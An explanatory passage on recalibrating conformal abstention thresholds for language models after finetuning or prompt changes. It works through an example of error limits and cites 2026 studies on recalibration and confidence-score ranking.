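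Calibrating on the latest task alone is like calibrating only on touched subjects, and for abstention it could be worse than the table suggests. Suppose a developer teaches a model some new contracts and recalibrates with 500 reworded questions about them. The model has just learned these facts, so it might get only ten wrong even if it never abstains. With a 5% limit on error over all questions, the conformal rule allows 24 wrong answers, so the system may answer everything.

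Now suppose that 5% of users' questions are about the contracts, and that a fifth of the other questions are unfamiliar to the model. If the finetuned model answers all of these unfamiliar questions incorrectly, it gets at least 19% of all questions wrong. The original model might have declined to answer most of the unfamiliar ones.

The developer therefore needs calibration questions about subjects the finetuning didn't cover too, and has to ask the model those questions again after every round of finetuning. The reference answers remain usable as long as the facts don't change, so most of the labelling is done once. However, if the developer uses the same questions to choose between several finetuned versions, they need new questions to set the chosen version's threshold.

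A new prompt can also invalidate a threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), switching to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning raised the error to 20.3%, above the 10% limit. Recalibration lowered it to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends recalibrating after any change to the model or the prompt.

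Recalibration can restore the error limit, but it can't improve how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models and three tasks. Finetuning made the scores' ranking of outputs worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104, and the direction could not be predicted from the original model. When the ranking gets worse, a recalibrated system has to decline more questions to stay within the same limit.
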